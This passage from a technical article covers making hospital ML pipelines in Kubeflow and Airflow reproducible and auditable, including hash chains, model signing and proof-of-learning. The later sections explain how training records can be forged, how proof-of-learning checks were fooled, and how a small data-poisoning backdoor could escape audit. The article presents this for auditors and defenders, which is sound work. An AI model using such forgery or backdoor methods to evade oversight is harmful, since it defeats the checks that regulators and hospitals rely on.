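    clean = clean_rows(rows=raw.outputs["rows"])
    feats = build_features(rows=clean.outputs["rows"])
    model = train(patients=feats.outputs["training"], seed=seed)
    test(model=model.outputs["model"], patients=feats.outputs["test"])
```

Calling `extract` here adds a step to the DAG without extracting anything. Kubeflow draws an arrow between two steps when one takes the other's output as input.

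Kubeflow's *Agent Guide*, written for developers and coding agents who work on the project, describes what happens next:

1. A compiler turns the Python code into a pipeline specification, a text file that lists the steps, their inputs and their images.
2. Kubeflow's API server converts the specification into a workflow for Argo Workflows, the engine that starts the containers in order.
3. For each step, a program called the driver works out the input values and how much memory and how many processors or GPUs to request.
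4. Kubernetes starts a pod, which is one container or a few that share a machine, from the step's image.
5. Inside the pod, a program called the launcher downloads the input artifacts, starts the Python code and uploads the outputs.

Editing the Python file does not change a specification already compiled from it. The specification can contain the source code of the steps, so it is worth saving with the January artifacts. Kubeflow's *kfp 2.18.2* (2026) warns that it can also contain passwords that a developer typed into the code, so the hospital should check for these before giving the specification to an outside investigator.

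The specification records the environment only as the name of an image. If the developer does not name one, Kubeflow uses a default image, which may change between releases. When a step starts, Kubeflow also installs its own Python package in the container, along with any others the developer has listed. To keep these packages fixed, the hospital should build them into its own image and refer to that image by digest.

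Files survive a run only if the step declares them as outputs. Alauda's *Kubeflow Pipelines Execution and Storage Behavior*, a vendor's guide, describes three places a step can write. Declared artifacts go to an object store and stay there as long as its retention policy allows. A workspace volume holds large intermediate files that several steps of one run share. The container's own disk disappears with the pod. If the cleaning step writes a list of the laboratory values it dropped to an ordinary local path, the list will be lost with the pod and unavailable to a later inquiry.

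A separate service, ML Metadata, records the status of each step and which artifacts are available. According to Kubeflow's *ML Metadata*, users can view how artifacts and steps connect, even across runs, in a lineage graph. In September the team can use the graph to trace the January model back through the features and the cleaned rows to the extract.

The graph may not identify who started the run. Kubeflow Pipelines has a standalone mode without a login, in which every user has full access to all pipelines, and a multi-user mode that relies on an identity provider. The standalone mode is simpler to install and suits testing, but a hospital that kept it for real retraining would have no account name to give an inquiry.

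### When the cache returns old data

Kubeflow Pipelines caches step outputs by default. If a step has already run with the same inputs and its output still exists, Kubeflow reuses that output and skips the step. If training crashes, the team can therefore resubmit the pipeline without repeating the extraction and cleaning.

To recognize a repeated step, Kubeflow computes a cache key from its description. The project's code documentation on pkg.go.dev gives the fields:

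| Part of the step | What goes into the key |
|---|---|
| Input artifacts | Their names |
| Input parameters | Their values |
| Output artifacts and parameters | Their specifications |
| Container | The image name, the command's arguments and the names of attached storage volumes |

Kubeflow's older documentation, for version 1.5, describes much the same fields and adds the ID of each input artifact. None of the fields is a hash of a file's contents.

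This can give the hospital an old model that carries a new date. For example, a nightly job might save the patient export to `exports/latest.csv`, and the pipeline's first step might receive that address as a parameter.

| | January run | April run |
|---|---|---|
| Image and command | Same | Same |
| Address of the data | exports/latest.csv | exports/latest.csv |
| Patients in the file | 58,000 | 60,000 |
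| Cache key | Same | Same |

In April, Kubeflow finds the January key, skips the extraction and passes January's rows to the cleaning step. That step has the same inputs as in January, so Kubeflow skips it too, and then every later step. The run ends within minutes and delivers January's model with January's test report. The clinical lead sees what appears to be a new model that performs exactly as well as the current one, and may approve it.

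Kubeflow's interface marks steps that came from the cache with a special icon, and Alauda's version reports them as "SKIPPED". Alauda tested caching by submitting the same small pipeline twice, and four steps of the second run came from the cache. Alauda warns in its guide that the cache cannot detect changed content behind an unchanged web address, database query or image tag.

One remedy is to make the contents part of the key. Alauda recommends passing a fixed object version, a digest or an explicit version as a parameter, as `data_version` does in the code above. A hash the pipeline computes from the export is better than a version typed in by hand, because people forget to update the version.

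The other remedy is to switch caching off for any step that reads data from outside the pipeline. An uncached step produces an artifact with a new ID, so the later steps that use it run again as well. Alauda does this for the main steps of its ready-made training pipelines, where the data at the source address may change. But a developer can also set caching for a whole run when submitting it, and in an example in Kubeflow's *Use Caching*, switching it on this way overrides a step that had it switched off. A colleague who submitted the hospital's pipeline that way would bring back the stale extraction without changing the code, so the hash is the safer remedy.

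For an inquiry, the team should switch caching off for the entire run. Otherwise Kubeflow, like DVC, may return the saved January model instead of training a new one. Caching would also invalidate the test of how much reruns vary. If the team submits the same training five times in a row with caching on, the last four models are copies of the first, and the variation appears to be zero.

### The future of ML Metadata

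Kubeflow's developers plan to drop the separate ML Metadata service. In *feat(backend): Replace MLMD with KFP Server APIs*, HumairAK (2025), one of the project's developers, proposed storing the records of steps and artifacts directly in the API server's database. The change touches about 550 files and would leave administrators with two fewer services to run. HumairAK expected it in version 3.0, which had not come out as of November 23, 2026, when the latest release of the Python package was 2.18.2.

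How the change happens matters to the hospital because its lineage records are in the old service. HumairAK left migrating existing data for later, and another contributor replied that the migration would be critical for existing users. An automated code review in the same discussion found that the draft let programs update a step's record after its run had ended. The developers may have fixed that since. Even so, the hospital should export the lineage of every model it has used on patients before it installs version 3.0. It should already have made a backup before installing version 2.15, which made a database change that administrators cannot reverse.

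On August 17, 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Kubernetes, moved Kubeflow to "graduated", its highest maturity level. To graduate, the project had to undergo an outside security audit, set up a formal steering committee and adopt a code of conduct (CNCF, 2026). A consultant quoted in the announcement expects the new status to ease approval by procurement and risk committees. None of those requirements concerns reproducibility or medical use, so a hospital's risk committee would still have to examine both.

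Graduation also does not bring long support. Kubeflow plans about two main releases a year, and volunteers support each one for roughly six months on a best-effort basis. For a hospital that installed the March 2026 release, that support would end in September, when the inquiry opens. Several vendors sell commercial support.

### The same steps in Airflow

In Airflow, the hospital's pipeline is a Python file that defines the tasks and their order, for example `extract >> clean >> build_features >> train >> test`. Several programs share the work:

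1. The DAG processor reads the file at regular intervals and stores the graph in the metadata database, usually PostgreSQL or MySQL.
2. When a run is due, the scheduler creates it in the database and looks for tasks whose predecessors have finished.
3. The executor, a part of the scheduler, sends each of these tasks to a worker, directly or through a queue.
4. The worker runs the task's code and reports whether it succeeded.
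5. The database stores the result, the start and end times and the number of attempts, and the scheduler looks for the next task.

An Airflow worker can be an ordinary server, and a task can be a Python function that uses whatever packages the server has. If the IT department updates those packages in June, a rerun in September uses the new ones. A hospital can avoid this by having Airflow start each task in a container from a recorded image. The German Cancer Research Center took a similar approach when it designed Kaapana, an open-source platform for analyzing radiology images. Airflow controlled the order of the steps, and each step, such as outlining an organ on a scan, ran in its own container on Kubernetes.

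Airflow leaves the storage of large files to the team. Its tasks use a feature called XCom to pass each other short values, typically file addresses, through the database. If the training task passes on the address `models/latest` and a July run overwrites the file there, investigators who follow the January run's record in September will find the July model. To prevent this, the team has to give each run its own folder, which Kubeflow's launcher does automatically.

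Airflow's design helps with reruns in two ways. Each scheduled run has a logical date, which stays the same however late the run happens. If the extraction uses that date as its cutoff, repeating the January run in September still extracts data up to January. Airflow also does not skip a task because an identical one ran earlier, so it cannot return a stale result the way Kubeflow's cache can.

### Which code a rerun uses

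Suppose the January cleaning step deleted every lactate value above 15 because a developer thought they were typing errors. In June another developer noticed the rule and removed it. If the hospital reruns the January run in September with the June code, the rerun will keep the high lactate values and won't reproduce the fault that the inquiry is looking for.

Reruns in Airflow 2 always used the latest code, according to Apache Airflow's *Release Notes* (2026). Airflow 3 introduced DAG bundles, which group DAG files with the scripts and settings files they need. Apache Airflow's *Dag Bundles* lists four types, only one of which can go back to old code.

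| Where the bundle's files are | Code that a rerun can use |
|---|---|
| Local folder (the default) | Latest only |
| Git repository | Original or latest |
| Amazon S3 storage | Latest only |
| Google Cloud Storage | Latest only |

With a Git bundle, each run records the commit it started with. All its tasks use that commit, even if someone changes the code during the run. A rerun can fetch the same commit.

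Airflow 3 also keeps versions of each DAG's structure, even for DAGs stored in local folders. The web interface can show that the January graph had five tasks and the July graph had six. This could mislead an investigator, because the interface shows the old graph even when Airflow no longer has the old code to run.

Users can repeat work in Airflow in two ways, which by default use different versions of the code. Clearing a finished run resets its tasks so that they run again, by default with the original code. A backfill creates runs for a range of past periods, by default with the latest code. If a cleaning rule changed in June and an engineer backfills January instead of clearing the January run, the new rule applies by default.

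Version 3.3, from July 2026, added a setting called `rerun_with_latest_version` that controls both. Airflow takes the first answer it finds in this order:

1. The choice in the request itself, such as a ticked box in the web interface
2. The setting in the DAG's own code
3. The setting for the whole installation
4. The defaults above

An engineering team that wants reruns to pick up the latest bug fixes can make that the default for the whole installation and still set the sepsis DAG to keep its original code. Anyone can override that setting in a single request, so the team should check which version a rerun used.

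Clearing a run and choosing the latest code version also changes the evidence, because Airflow updates the run's record to that version. The January run would then appear with a September commit. The team should export the record before anyone clears the run. It would be better to leave the original run alone and repeat the work on a separate Airflow installation. A Git bundle can follow a particular commit as well as a branch, so the second installation can start a new run from January's code.

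Another setting, `disable_bundle_versioning`, turns the tracking off altogether. Runs then have no recorded version, and `rerun_with_latest_version` has no effect.

Bundles do not version everything a DAG needs to run, although Apache Airflow describes them that way. A commit leaves out the packages on the worker. It also leaves out Airflow's variables and connections, which are settings that administrators keep in the database or another store and that tasks look up as they run. If the alert threshold is a variable, rerunning January's code in September uses September's threshold. Airflow also loads triggers, which are small pieces of code that wait for an event such as the arrival of the nightly export, from the installed software rather than the bundle.

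### What Airflow's event log records

To find out who took an action, the team can check Airflow's event log, which the web interface calls the audit log. An entry gives the time, the type of action, the account, and the DAG, run or task involved. For example, it might show that a data scientist's account cleared the training task at 09:14 on April 2.

The event log is necessary because users can change a task's status by hand. Suppose a data check fails in April because 8% of heart rates are missing. A user can mark the check as successful, and the run continues to training. The run history then shows the check as passed, and only the event log shows that a person intervened. Version 3.3 made such changes easier by letting users mark many runs as successful, or delete them, at once. It also lets users attach a note when they clear a run, which would be a good place to state the reason.

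Since the same version, Airflow has hidden the values of all variables in this log. This protects passwords, but the log can then show who changed the alert threshold without showing the old or new value. The hospital should keep the threshold in Git, where both values are visible.

Approval can be a step in the DAG. Airflow can hold a task in the "awaiting_input" state until a person responds, so the pipeline could stop after testing and wait for the clinical lead. The decision then becomes part of that run's record, which is stronger evidence than two people's memory of a meeting.

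Airflow stores these records in its database, and administrators use the command `airflow db clean` to delete old ones and keep the database fast. A hospital that runs it every three months could lose the January history before the inquiry unless it first exports the records of each retraining.

### Parallel steps, queues and GPUs

Both engines can run two steps at the same time if neither needs the other's output. The hospital could use this to train its model with 20 seeds. In Kubeflow, the `ParallelFor` loop creates one training step for each seed, and its `parallelism` setting limits how many run at once. Airflow can also create one task for each item in a list. With four GPUs, training would take 11.5 hours instead of 46.

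The seed is a parameter of the training step only, so the extraction, cleaning and feature steps keep the same cache keys, and Kubeflow can reuse their results for a later batch of seeds.

Parallel steps can finish in a different order each time. Suppose the team speeds up feature building by splitting the patients into eight parts by year of admission, and a final step joins the parts in the order they arrive. The rows can then reach training in a different order in each run, as they can after an unsorted query. The joining step should sort the rows by a fixed key. Airflow had a similar problem, and a fix in version 3.3 makes requests for the results of parallel tasks return them in a stable order.

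The engines also differ in how they assign GPUs to tasks. In Kubeflow, the pipeline's code specifies how many GPUs the training step needs, and Kubernetes starts the step's pod on a machine with that many free or keeps it waiting. If several teams compete for GPUs, administrators can add Kueue, a queuing system for Kubernetes. Airflow on ordinary servers uses named queues. For example, the training task can go to a queue called "gpu", from which only the worker on the GPU server takes tasks. An Airflow pool, which limits how many tasks run at once, can keep two training tasks from running together, but it only counts tasks and does not check whether anyone else is using the GPU.

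A step that requests one GPU may get any GPU model in the cluster, so the September rerun may round numbers differently from the January run. To prevent this, the team has to restrict the step to machines with the right GPU model, through Kubernetes labels or a queue that only those machines serve. The step may then wait longer to start, but this hardly matters for a workflow that runs four times a year.

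### Steps that run more than once

Both engines can retry a failed step automatically, which helps when a network connection drops briefly. But a step can fail after it has done part of its work, so each step must be idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once.

Suppose the extraction is adding 60,000 patients to a shared table and loses its connection after 40,000. The retry adds all 60,000, so the table now has 100,000 rows, with 40,000 patients in it twice. If the pipeline then randomly assigns 80% of rows to training and 20% to testing, the two copies of a patient have a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) of landing in different groups. About 12,800 patients would be in both groups, which is a form of data leakage, and no step would report an error.

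The extraction is safe to repeat if it writes to a new folder for each run and empties that folder before each attempt. A later step should use the folder only after the extraction has finished. Actions outside the pipeline should also be safe to repeat. A deployment step, for example, should check whether the ward server already has the new model before restarting the server again.

A repeated step can also receive different input. If the first attempt queries the live record system at 02:00 and the second at 02:40, staff may have entered new results in between. Both attempts get the same rows if the query selects only results entered before a fixed cutoff time.

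When a step is retried, the records have to show which attempt produced the artifact. NewReleases' *github kubeflow/pipelines 2.16.1* lists fixes that keep a separate log for each retry, repeat a failed artifact upload, and remove duplicate entries in ML Metadata. A hospital running an earlier version should be wary of its records of retried steps.

Some failures should not lead to a retry. If a data check finds that heart rates are missing, trying again three times only delays the warning. Since version 3.3, teams using Airflow can write a retry policy that depends on the type of error, so that a lost connection leads to another attempt and a failed check stops the run.

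The same version lets a task save small pieces of information that a later attempt can read. A long training task could record its last saved checkpoint and continue from there. The information can also persist between runs, which puts reproducibility at risk. If the cleaning task stores the average heart rate in July to fill gaps, a September rerun of the January run may fill January's gaps with July's average. That average is in neither Git nor the data extract. The team should pass anything that affects the model as a parameter or an artifact, and use this store only for progress markers.

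### Four tools compared

There are few direct comparisons of the two engines. In one, Marcos-Mercadé and colleagues built the same two small projects in each of four open-source tools. One project recognized handwritten digits, and the other used an existing language model to judge whether 500 film reviews were positive. Besides Kubeflow Pipelines and Airflow, they tested MLflow, which records experiments and keeps a model registry, and Metaflow, a tool developed by Netflix that lets data scientists write pipelines in ordinary Python. They scored each tool from 0 to 10 on six criteria.

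| Criterion | Weight | MLflow | Airflow | Metaflow | Kubeflow Pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of installation | 15% | 9 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Flexible configuration | 15% | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Work with other tools | 20% | 7 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Ease of adapting code | 15% | 8 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Clarity of results | 15% | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Documentation and support | 20% | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 8.30 | 8.25 | 7.15 | 7.05 |

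The scores are the researchers' judgments after using the tools, and small changes would alter the ranking. One more point on any criterion would put Airflow ahead of MLflow. Kubeflow Pipelines scored 5 for adapting code after the team wrote its pipelines by hand as configuration files, but developers can also define them in Python, as in the example above. An 8 on that criterion would raise its total to 7.50 and put it third.

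The tools also ran under unequal conditions. MLflow and Airflow ran on small rented servers, and Kubeflow Pipelines ran on a one-machine test cluster. Metaflow ran in an online trial environment because the team could not get its web interface to work locally. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the tools perform under heavy workloads.

The main gap for the hospital is that no criterion covers repeating an old run. The closest criterion is clarity of results, which includes traceability and versioning and counts for 15%. The researchers' Airflow server scored 8 on it, although its DAG files were copied automatically into a local folder and a rerun could only have used the latest code.

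The comparison's practical observations are more useful. MLflow cannot define a pipeline, so it can complement an orchestrator but not replace one. Kubeflow Pipelines was the hardest to install, and the researchers recommend it mainly to organizations that already have a Kubernetes cluster and staff who can run it. A hospital that retrains one model four times a year would find it hard to justify a cluster for that alone. Airflow with a Git bundle, a container for each task and a separate model registry would probably serve it better. If the hospital already runs Kubernetes, Kubeflow Pipelines gives it the fixed specification and the stored artifacts with less work, as long as the team controls caching.

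### What each engine keeps fixed

The table assumes Airflow 3 and a rerun of the January run in September.

| What the rerun needs | Kubeflow Pipelines | Airflow |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the steps | By default, in the compiled specification | If the DAG is in a Git bundle |
| Code of the steps | By default if the specification contains it; otherwise if the team names the image by digest | If the code is in a Git bundle |
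| Cutoff date | If the team passes it as a parameter | By default, as the logical date, if the code uses it |
| Alert threshold and other settings | By default for the run's parameters | If they are in Git; not if they are Airflow variables |
| Installed packages | If they are all in an image named by digest | If each task runs in an image named by digest |
| Intermediate files | By default for declared artifacts, until the store deletes them | If the team stores them in a separate folder for each run |
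| Source data | If the team saves a copy and passes its version or hash | If the team saves a copy and the code reads that copy |
| Random seed | If the team passes it as a parameter and the code uses it | If the team records it and the code uses it |
| GPU model | If the team restricts the step to certain machines | If the team restricts the queue to certain machines |
| Order of additions on the GPU | Never; the training code has to do it | Never; the training code has to do it |
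| Answers from a remote language model | Never; the team has to save them | Never; the team has to save them |

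## Audit trails and what an outside auditor can check

With the right settings, either engine gives the hospital what it needs to repeat the January run. But even with an investigator watching, the hospital's staff would be running its own software on its own records. To find out who approved the model, and to check any answer independently, the inquiry also has to know who could have changed those records since January.

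### Logs, lineage and audit trails

A system's records serve different purposes, though people often call them all "logs". Suppose the clinical lead approves the January model and the ward server starts using it at 14:05 on January 20. The server's debugging log, which developers use to find faults, gets a line such as "model loaded in 3.2 seconds". The lineage connects the model file to the run that produced it, and so to that run's data and code. The audit trail, which health care rules define in their own way, gets an entry with the time, the clinical lead's user account, the old and new model versions, and her reason for the change.

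| The inquiry's question | Debugging log | Lineage | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version gave the score? | Yes, if the server logs the version with each score | Usually not, because it stops at the model file | Only which version was in use at the time |
| What data, code and settings made it? | Fragments | Yes | Only who changed them, and when |
| Can the hospital make it again? | Helps to explain a failed rerun | Lists what the rerun needs | No |
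| Who approved it? | No | No | Yes, by account |
| Can an outsider check the answers? | Hardly | Only by trusting whoever runs the database | Partly, if the protection works |

### What a lineage event looks like

Each orchestrator stores lineage in its own way, so an auditor who visits three hospitals might have to learn three formats. OpenLineage, an open-source standard, gives them a common one. A tool sends a short message when a step starts and another when it ends. The message for the end of the January training step might look like this:

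```
{
  "eventType": "COMPLETE",
  "eventTime": "2026-01-12T03:41:07Z",
  "run": {"runId": "3f5c1e0a-7d42-4b7e-9a61-2c8d5e0f1b34"},
  "job": {"namespace": "sepsis", "name": "train"},
  "inputs": [{"namespace": "store", "name": "features/2026-01-12"}],
  "outputs": [{"namespace": "store", "name": "models/sepsis-12"}],
  "producer": "<address of the software that sent this>",
  "schemaURL": "<address of the format's definition>"
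}
```

The event for the feature-building step lists `features/2026-01-12` as an output. If another step's event lists the same name as an input, the software that collects the events draws an arrow between the two steps. A matching name doesn't prove that the file's contents are the same, so the hospital should add the file's hash in a "facet", an optional block of extra information.

OpenLineage requires one START event for each run and one COMPLETE, ABORT or FAIL event to end it. This helps an auditor find runs that the hospital did not mention. If the store holds six START events for training in January and the test report describes one model, the auditor should ask about the other five, because the hospital may have trained six models and reported only the one that happened to score best.

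Plain lists of inputs and outputs can also mislead. If one step reads a table of patients and a table of laboratory results, then writes a training file and a test file, a reader might assume that both tables fed both files. A newer facet lets the tool record which input fed which output. According to OpenLineage, software that reads the events should not assume any other links when this facet is present.

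The event above does not identify a person. PROV, an older standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes lineage using entities (such as files), activities (such as steps) and agents (the people or programs responsible). A hospital could use PROV to link an approval to the files it covered.

### Why the orchestrator's own database is weak evidence

Airflow keeps its run history, approvals and event log in one database, and a database administrator can usually change any row. A single command could change which account is recorded as having approved the January model, and the web interface would show the new account with no sign of the change. Many databases can log such commands, but often the same administrator controls that log too.

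Chen and colleagues point out that someone can regenerate logs after training as well as edit them. An administrator who reran the pipeline in August with the server's clock set back to January could produce a complete set of records with consistent dates and hashes.

Even honest hospital staff cannot prove their honesty with records they could have rewritten. One remedy is to copy every event, as it happens, to a system run by other people, where the pipeline's account can add entries but not change or delete them. A forger would then need help from the people who run that system. If the records are too sensitive or too large to copy, the hospital can use a hash chain, and the outside party then needs to keep only a short string.

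### A hash chain with three entries

Each entry in a hash chain includes the previous entry's hash, just as a Git commit includes its parent's. Real systems compute the hash with a formula such as SHA-256. This example uses a much simpler one that a reader can check on a calculator. It adds the previous hash to the number in the entry, multiplies the sum by 31, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder.

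| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data check: 8% of heart rates missing | 31 × (0 + 8) = 248 | 248 |
| 2. Test report: model caught 71% of sepsis cases | 31 × (248 + 71) = 9,889 | 916 |
| 3. Clinical lead approved the model at 14:05 | 31 × (916 + 1,405) = 71,951 | 167 |

In August, someone changes 71% to 81% in the second entry. An auditor who recomputes its hash gets 31 × (248 + 81) = 10,199, which leaves a remainder of 229, not the stored 916. The forger can replace 916 with 229, but then the third entry's hash no longer matches, because 31 × (229 + 1,405) = 50,654 leaves 804, not the stored 167. If the forger also replaces 167 with 804, the chain is consistent again.

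An auditor needs more than the chain itself to detect this last version. One who wrote down 167 in January would see that the chain now ends in 804 instead. That outside copy would also reveal the deletion of the third entry, which would leave an internally consistent chain ending in 916.

The latest hash in the audit trail has to be stored where the hospital cannot change it, such as with a regulator, a notary or a public log. The hospital should send it often. If it sends one only on Mondays, someone can still rewrite Tuesday's entries on Wednesday without being detected.

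With the calculator formula, adding 997 to any entry's number leaves the hash unchanged, so a forger could easily find a different entry with the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

Like a hash tree, a hash chain cannot expose an entry that was false when the software wrote it. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) hash-chained every action and weight update from the training of small models that learn by trial and error, then replayed the recorded actions in the same simulated environments. According to the paper, passing both the chain check and the replay test shows that nobody altered the stored record and that the environment responds as recorded. It does not show that the record came from the claimed training procedure, or that the logging program did not falsify it.

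### Signed statements of origin

A hash chain does not identify who wrote an entry. Digital signatures partly solve this problem. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the file.

Software developers use signed statements to record where a program came from, and the same formats work for models. The *Statement layer specification* of in-toto, an open-source project, divides a statement into four parts: an identifier for the format's version, a "subject" that lists the files by name and hash, a "predicate type" that identifies the kind of claim, and a "predicate" that contains the claim. For the January model, the subject would be the model file, and the predicate might record that the hospital's training server built it from a certain Git commit and patient extract.

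How far an auditor can trust such a statement depends on who could have forged it. SLSA, a set of security levels for software, grades this. Its *Build* track describes a level 0 with no requirements and three levels above it. SLSA was written for software packages, but the hospital can treat a training run as the build.

| Level | What it requires | How someone at the hospital could still cheat |
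|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build happened | Edit the record, or write a false one |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Attack the platform deliberately, which may be easy |
| 3 | The platform also isolates runs and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Exploit a flaw that is beyond most attackers |

At SLSA level 2, the training code might be able to read the signing key, so a data scientist could sign a false record. The level is still meant to deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. At level 3, the training code cannot reach the key. Platform administrators still hold it, so a hospital that runs its own platform should choose administrators who did not build the model.

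OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has a format for signing models. A model often consists of several files, such as weights, settings and the vocabulary of a language model. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature is a separate file, so signing does not change the model. That file contains an in-toto statement, according to the documentation of the signing program, *model-signing 1.1.1*.

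The hospital can sign with its own key, or it can use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a login identity. Sigstore also records each signing in a public log called Rekor, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* notes that anyone can check a signature against it. The log entries are dated, so the inquiry can check when a model was signed, since a model signed in September could not have an entry from January.

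A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. That person could be a thief who stole the key, or an employee who never opened the test report. The signature does not show which data trained the model or how well the model performs, so a model that misses half of all sepsis cases can still have a valid one. Maruseac and colleagues plan to work with an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, to add details such as data sources and hardware. The group's paper, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), describes the goal as tamper-proof metadata records. These details would be protected against later changes, but they would still be the signer's own claims.

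### Three ways to check a model

Auditability is the extent to which someone outside the team can check claims about a model. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) associates it with collecting and preserving machine-readable evidence, such as the origin of the data, training settings and test results. The team must preserve this evidence, but an auditor must also be able to test it, and stronger tests take more resources.

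| Check | What the auditor needs | Likely cost for the sepsis model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the records | Lineage, audit trail, signatures and an outside copy of the last hash | A few days of work | Entries that were false from the start |
| Testing the model afresh | The model file and new patients | Weeks, mostly to collect cases and confirm diagnoses | How the model came about, and faults that only rare inputs trigger |
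| Re-executing the training | All the saved inputs and a suitable machine | Days to set up, then hours of computing | Mistakes in the declared data and code |

An auditor who tests the model on new patients doesn't have to trust the hospital's records, but does need enough patients. Suppose the hospital claims that its model catches 80% of sepsis cases, and the auditor tests it on 200 new cases. The 95% range for chance variation is about 5.5 percentage points in either direction. A result of 71% would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, while chance could easily explain a result of 77%. The auditor would need about 1,500 cases to narrow the range to 2 points in either direction.

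Even 1,500 cases would probably not reveal a backdoor, a hidden rule that someone plants by adding doctored examples to the training data. For example, the model might give a low score whenever one laboratory value is exactly 2.222, which almost never happens with ordinary patients. If the auditor retrains the model from the declared data and gets a bit-for-bit identical copy, no undeclared examples can have gone into the original.

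Health care and other fields have many designs for such checks but few tests of them. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of how teams put responsible AI into practice in machine learning operations. Many proposed an architecture or a prototype, but fewer tested it under realistic production conditions or over a long period. When the two reviewers first decided which full papers to include, their agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the selection involved a lot of judgment.

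Retraining the sepsis model takes about two hours, so an auditor with the inputs can repeat all of it. Repeating the training of a large language model would cost as much as the original run, and a new seed would produce a different model. But *SciCheck* (2026) points out that if the developer commits to a starting state and a sequence of batches, an auditor can repeat a few steps and should get the same weights apart from rounding. Several methods therefore check a long training run in short stretches.

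### Proof-of-learning

The best-known of these methods comes from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted a developer to be able to prove that it had done the work of training a model, for example in a dispute over a stolen model or when a client pays someone else to train one. The method has four steps:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps, along with the list of examples in each batch, hashes of the data and the training settings.
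2. The auditor picks a saved state W_t and repeats the next k steps with the recorded batches.
3. The auditor compares the result, W′, with the developer's next saved state, W.
4. The stretch passes if the distance between them is below a tolerance δ:

d(W, W′) < δ

The tolerance must be larger than rounding differences but much smaller than the distance between two separately trained models. To save time, the auditor checks only the largest changes in each pass through the data, on the assumption that a forged history would contain suspicious jumps.

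Jia and colleagues argued that a forger who had only the final model would have to work backward through training, which takes at least as much computation as training honestly. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they could produce a valid proof with much less computation.

One of their attacks exploits the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance δ is 0.1 and the stolen model is at a distance of 5 from a random starting point. The forger draws a straight line between the two and lists 100 invented states along it, each 0.05 from the next. The forger then alters the training examples so that training on them barely changes the weights. An auditor who starts from state 12 and trains for k steps therefore ends up about 0.05 from state 13, which is within the tolerance, so the invented history passes.

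Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included all seven original authors, re-examined this work in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They could not get one of Zhang's attacks to work, and found that the attack described above needed a generous tolerance. It succeeded with k at 100 and δ at 0.1 but failed when both values, which the auditor sets, were ten times smaller. However, they also found attacks of their own that worked across different settings and took even less computation. They showed too that checking only the largest changes lets a forger steer the auditor toward stretches of training that will pass.

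They concluded that nobody can yet build a provably secure version. Setting the best tolerance would require a precise theory of how rounding and other noise affect training, and no such theory exists. It is also an open question whether someone who has the final weights can construct a valid history with less computation than training takes, although they knew of no practical attack that does this. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a robust proof-of-learning as an unsolved problem.

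*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes that if two different training histories can lead to the same model, the model appears to have been both trained and not trained on some examples. In health care, the most troubling consequence is that a hospital that had wrongly used a patient's records could present a history without them.

Choosing stretches at random avoids the steering problem, but the auditor can still miss a small falsification. Suppose a history has 800 stretches and the auditor repeats 40. The auditor has about a 99% chance of finding at least one falsified stretch if the developer falsified 80, but only a 5% chance if the developer falsified one. A backdoor may need only a few doctored examples, so it could easily fit into a single stretch.

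Later methods make forgery harder. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the batch at every step in a signed chain, then replay occasional steps. They prove that a change to the weights must either show up in the fingerprint or alter so many weights that a replay is likely to catch it. For a model with 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), recording slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. This speed depends on having a disguised program on the developer's own computer sign the chain, and the method assumes that the developer cannot copy or alter that program. A cryptographic proof could replace this assumption, but one such system they cite takes up to a second per step for a model of only 10 million parameters.

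*OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the corrections that training calculates at each step, and accepts mismatches within a tolerance based on measured differences between machines. *ReplayAudit* (2026) covers fine-tuning by an outside contractor and checks selected stretches of the training run by deterministic replay.

### Open-1B, a training run that anyone can repeat

The company Gensyn instead removed the tolerance. In September 2026 it released Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Donaghy and colleagues, who built it, call it the first fully auditable open-source language model. Anyone can repeat any of its 80,957 training steps and should get exactly the same bits, on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor.

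To make this possible, the team had to fix the order of everything that affects the result:

- **Arithmetic.** Gensyn's library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every type of chip and makes each chip follow the same rounding rules. Where chips differ in what they can do, all of them follow the least capable one.
- **Random numbers.** The library calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so it does not matter how many processors share the work.
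- **Data.** The training text forms one fixed sequence of numbered pieces. Adding GPUs changes which GPU reads a piece but not which pieces belong to a step.
- **Communication.** The 48 GPUs combine their results in a fixed order, which a single machine can imitate.

After each training step, the software hashed the batches, the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's state (the running averages that training uses to set the size of each weight update). Gensyn published these hashes, the full training data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

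To check a step, an auditor loads the state before it and runs the audit program. The program recomputes the 48 GPUs' shares of the work one after another, adds up the results in the same order as the cluster, updates the weights and compares the new hash with the published one. If the step falls between two checkpoints, the auditor would first have to replay the steps since the earlier one. Gensyn also used the hashes itself when engineering problems forced it to restart the run several times, and each time the team confirmed that the repeated steps matched the old ones.

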